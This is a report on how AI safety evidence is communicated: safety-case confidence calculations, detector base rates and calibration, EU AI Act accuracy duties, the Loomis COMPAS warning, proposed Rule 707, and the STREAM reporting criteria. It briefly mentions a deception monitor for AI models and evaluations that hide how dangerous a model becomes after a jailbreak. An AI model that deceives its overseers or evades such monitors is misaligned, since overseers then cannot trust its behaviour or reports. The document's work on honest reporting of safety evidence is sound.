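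The analysis covers one small part of a safety case, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three narrower ones: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day. Each narrower claim needs two probabilities, one for the claim given its evidence and one for a supporting assumption. A seventh probability covers the step combining the three claims.

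Barrett and colleagues combined the seven probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1. To reach 95 percent confidence overall, with equal confidence in every part, each part needs about 99.3 percent:

- Product: 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

The result falls sharply when the probabilities are lower. As an illustration, the researchers assigned the seven parts probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gave 17 percent. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the other method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

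These calculations assume that the claim fails if any part fails. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent, which is doubtful when the same team and budget support all of them. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but that method gives a valid lower limit without it, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Under both methods, each added step that carries any doubt lowers the resulting confidence, so a more thorough argument can score lower. Barrett and colleagues agree with the method's creators, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute measures of confidence.

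When a detector supplies evidence for a safety case, its recall could easily be mistaken for confidence in a claim. The first claim in the example is that monitoring detects *every* new type of attack. A monitor with 90 percent recall is more likely than not to miss at least one of seven attacks if its misses are independent, so that recall is evidence against the claim.

For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. A short text should explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with actual probabilities and losses. An evaluator can add a signed judgment, called a sentencing statement, that covers the doubts they explored and the evidence that could disprove the case. In the sample diagram, numerical confidence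 is low although the other ratings are good, and the researchers expect this to prompt justified questions from the executive.

One recommendation is to state risks negatively, as a 10 percent chance of harm instead of a 90 percent chance of no harm, because positive wording can encourage risk-taking. This is hard to apply to a detector because acting on a flag and ignoring it can both hurt someone. People are more likely to act when told that 31 percent of flags are right than when told that 69 percent are wrong, so a neutral statement has to give both counts.

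Barrett and colleagues did not report testing the diagram on executives or anyone else. They call for randomised trials with different groups of readers, run without the people who designed the visuals. Such trials matter because a plausible design can lead people to worse choices, as a low-confidence label did in the wildfire experiment by Fygenson and colleagues. The proposed diagram contains several ratings of that kind.

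### The EU AI Act

None of the main disclosure rules for AI systems explicitly requires calibration or base rates. The closest provisions in the EU's AI Act apply to providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the current text of the law, lists what providers must include in the instructions for organisations that use these systems: the level of accuracy, the metrics used, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, information to help users interpret the output. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and "relevant accuracy metrics", but doesn't specify which metrics.

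The example detector's provider could argue that "97.9 percent accurate" meets the duty to declare accuracy, even though most of the detector's flags are wrong. A regulator could reasonably reply that a change in the base rate is a foreseeable circumstance that affects the figure, and that nobody can interpret a flag properly without knowing the base rate. The text supports the regulator's reading but doesn't state it explicitly.

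These duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of the two articles unchanged but lets the Commission limit them for AI in products where product safety law already offers equal protection.

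A technical standard could still settle which metrics count. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a European standard for AI accuracy. Even a good standard would have limited reach, because the AI Act's instructions are for organisations that use a high-risk system. A legislator or journalist may never see them, and a detector that only screens chatbot conversations does not obviously belong to any of the high-risk areas above.

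### American courts

The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had seen high scores from the risk assessment tool COMPAS before sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis objected that he could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

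The court ordered that every report to a judge with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning. It contains five cautions:

- The developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
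- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.
- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The caution about Wisconsin comes closest to addressing calibration and distribution shift. From it, a judge learns that the score may be wrong for local defendants, but not in which direction or by how much. Nothing in the list requires that the judge be told what share of defendants with a given score went on to reoffend, or what share of all defendants did. Those two figures would help a judge more than a general warning, as ProPublica's Florida figures on violent crime illustrate.

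The opinion itself cites a California study in which the tool's general scale reached ".70, which is the conventional standard", but the main text doesn't name the measure, so readers can't tell what the figure means. It is probably an AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. One justice, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

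The court expected regular updates to the warning, and said that a Wisconsin validation study should lead to either removing the relevant caution or explaining the results. The updated warning could include the measured reoffending rate for each score band.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence, including evidence from AI. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party offering the evidence would have to show that the output is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. These requirements don't mention calibration or base rates, but an opponent could use the third to challenge a detector whose error rates come from data very different from the data in the case.

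The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and that the body above it sent the proposal back in June for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

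Even if the rule took effect, it would govern only whether a court admits a number. A detector with well-measured error rates could pass the test, and jurors could then mistake its 90 percent recall for a 90 percent chance of guilt.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Voluntary standards can set more detailed reporting requirements than laws do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria include giving confidence intervals and the number of test runs, and stating which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If a model graded the answers, developers should also report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts and how closely they matched.

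The checklist has no item on calibration or base rates. That is reasonable for many of these tests, because the share of correct answers to a fixed set of questions doesn't depend on how common misuse is. The omission matters more for automated graders. One of the standard's model answers reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the grader and three experts on 192 responses. A rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of grades agree on the order of the responses. If a grader gave every response 20 points too many, the correlation could still be perfect, but the model's reported capability would be much too high. For yes-or-no grades, readers need the grader's recall and false positive rate to correct the result.

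In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The researchers chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, so others at the time were probably worse. The companies wrote the three reports before the standard existed, and the comparison doesn't cover what developers have done since.

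### The incentive to choose flattering figures

If the rules let a developer choose the metric, the developer can pick whichever figure looks best. Each of these statements is true of the example detector.

| What a company wants to show | What it can truthfully report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works well | "97.9 percent accurate" | 69 percent of flags are wrong at a base rate of 1 in 100 |
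| Flags are reliable | "98 percent precision" | Half of the test conversations were harmful |
| Harm is rare on its service | "We flag 0.3 percent of conversations" | The threshold is 0.95, so the detector misses 70 of 100 harmful conversations |
| Harm is common and customers need a detector | "We flag 10.9 percent of conversations" | The threshold is 0.3, so 91 percent of flags are wrong |

McCaslin and colleagues describe similar choices in AI evaluations. A developer can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak by testing it only with its safeguards on, or can choose a scoring method that gives a favorable result. They cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx, as examples of companies that misled the public about safety. Those cases show what commercial pressure can lead to, but they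 aren't evidence that AI developers have done the same.

A test result can mislead readers even if nobody chose it to look good. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggested no increase in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. Reed and colleagues note that in a harder format, where the model had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The test's developer recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so there is no sign of deliberate selection, but the reported scores still gave readers the wrong impression.

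Barrett and colleagues expect a subtler version of the problem, in which a team that wants to show its system is safe unconsciously prefers tests the system will pass. They recommend appointing people to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. For a detector, an outside reviewer could label a random sample of the company's traffic and calculate the error rates.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. Attackers could use a published threshold, and examples from a weapons test could themselves be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen them. A developer can also choose its metrics and threshold before seeing the results, and report the same set every time. That would prevent the kind of confusion seen in the EU scanning reports, where four providers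 calculated their error ratios in four different ways.

Honest reporting can also be bad for business. A company that admits that 69 percent of its flags are wrong will look worse than a competitor that publishes only its accuracy, even if the competitor's detector is worse. Disclosure rules could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to publish the same figures. The AI Act's open-ended duty does not require this.

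### A model statement

The statement below is for an executive or legislator who must decide what happens to flagged conversations. It uses the example detector and assumes that reviewers measured its error rates on 1,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations.

| Statement | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Of every 10,000 conversations, the detector flags about 288. About 90 of these are harmful and 198 are harmless." | This answers the question most readers have, how often a flag is right, and spares them the calculation. Giving both counts avoids favoring one decision. |
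| "It misses about 10 of every 100 harmful conversations." | A company can make flags look very reliable by raising the threshold, at the price of more misses. |
| "These figures assume that 100 of every 10,000 conversations are harmful. If only 10 were, about 9 of 209 flags would be right." | The base rate changes the answer more than anything else here. OpenAI left it out when it published the precision and recall of its deception monitor. |
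| "Reviewers measured the error rates in October 2026 on English conversations from this product. Because the sample was limited, the share of right flags could be anywhere from 27 to 36 percent. New kinds of users or attacks could move it outside that range." | Error rates apply to particular data at a particular time. A numerical range costs little trust, but it covers only sampling error, so the warning has to come with it. |
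| "A conversation's score is not the chance that it is harmful." | Readers would otherwise take a score of 0.7 for a 70 percent chance, when it is about 14 percent. |
| "Acting on a flag makes sense if missing a harmful conversation is more than about 2 times as bad as acting on a harmless one. If only 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, it has to be more than about 22 times as bad." | This leaves the value judgment to the decision maker and shows how much depends on it. |

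Nobody has tested this statement on readers, though experiments support several of its parts, including counts and numerical ranges. A busy minister may read only the first line, so that line should always include the base rate, even in a headline or on a slide: "If 1 in 100 conversations is harmful, about 90 of 288 flags are right."

A company that has not measured its detector's errors can't fill in most of the table. It can write: "The detector flagged this conversation. We have not measured how often its flags are right on this product." That may be enough reason to have someone read the conversation, but not to close an account.
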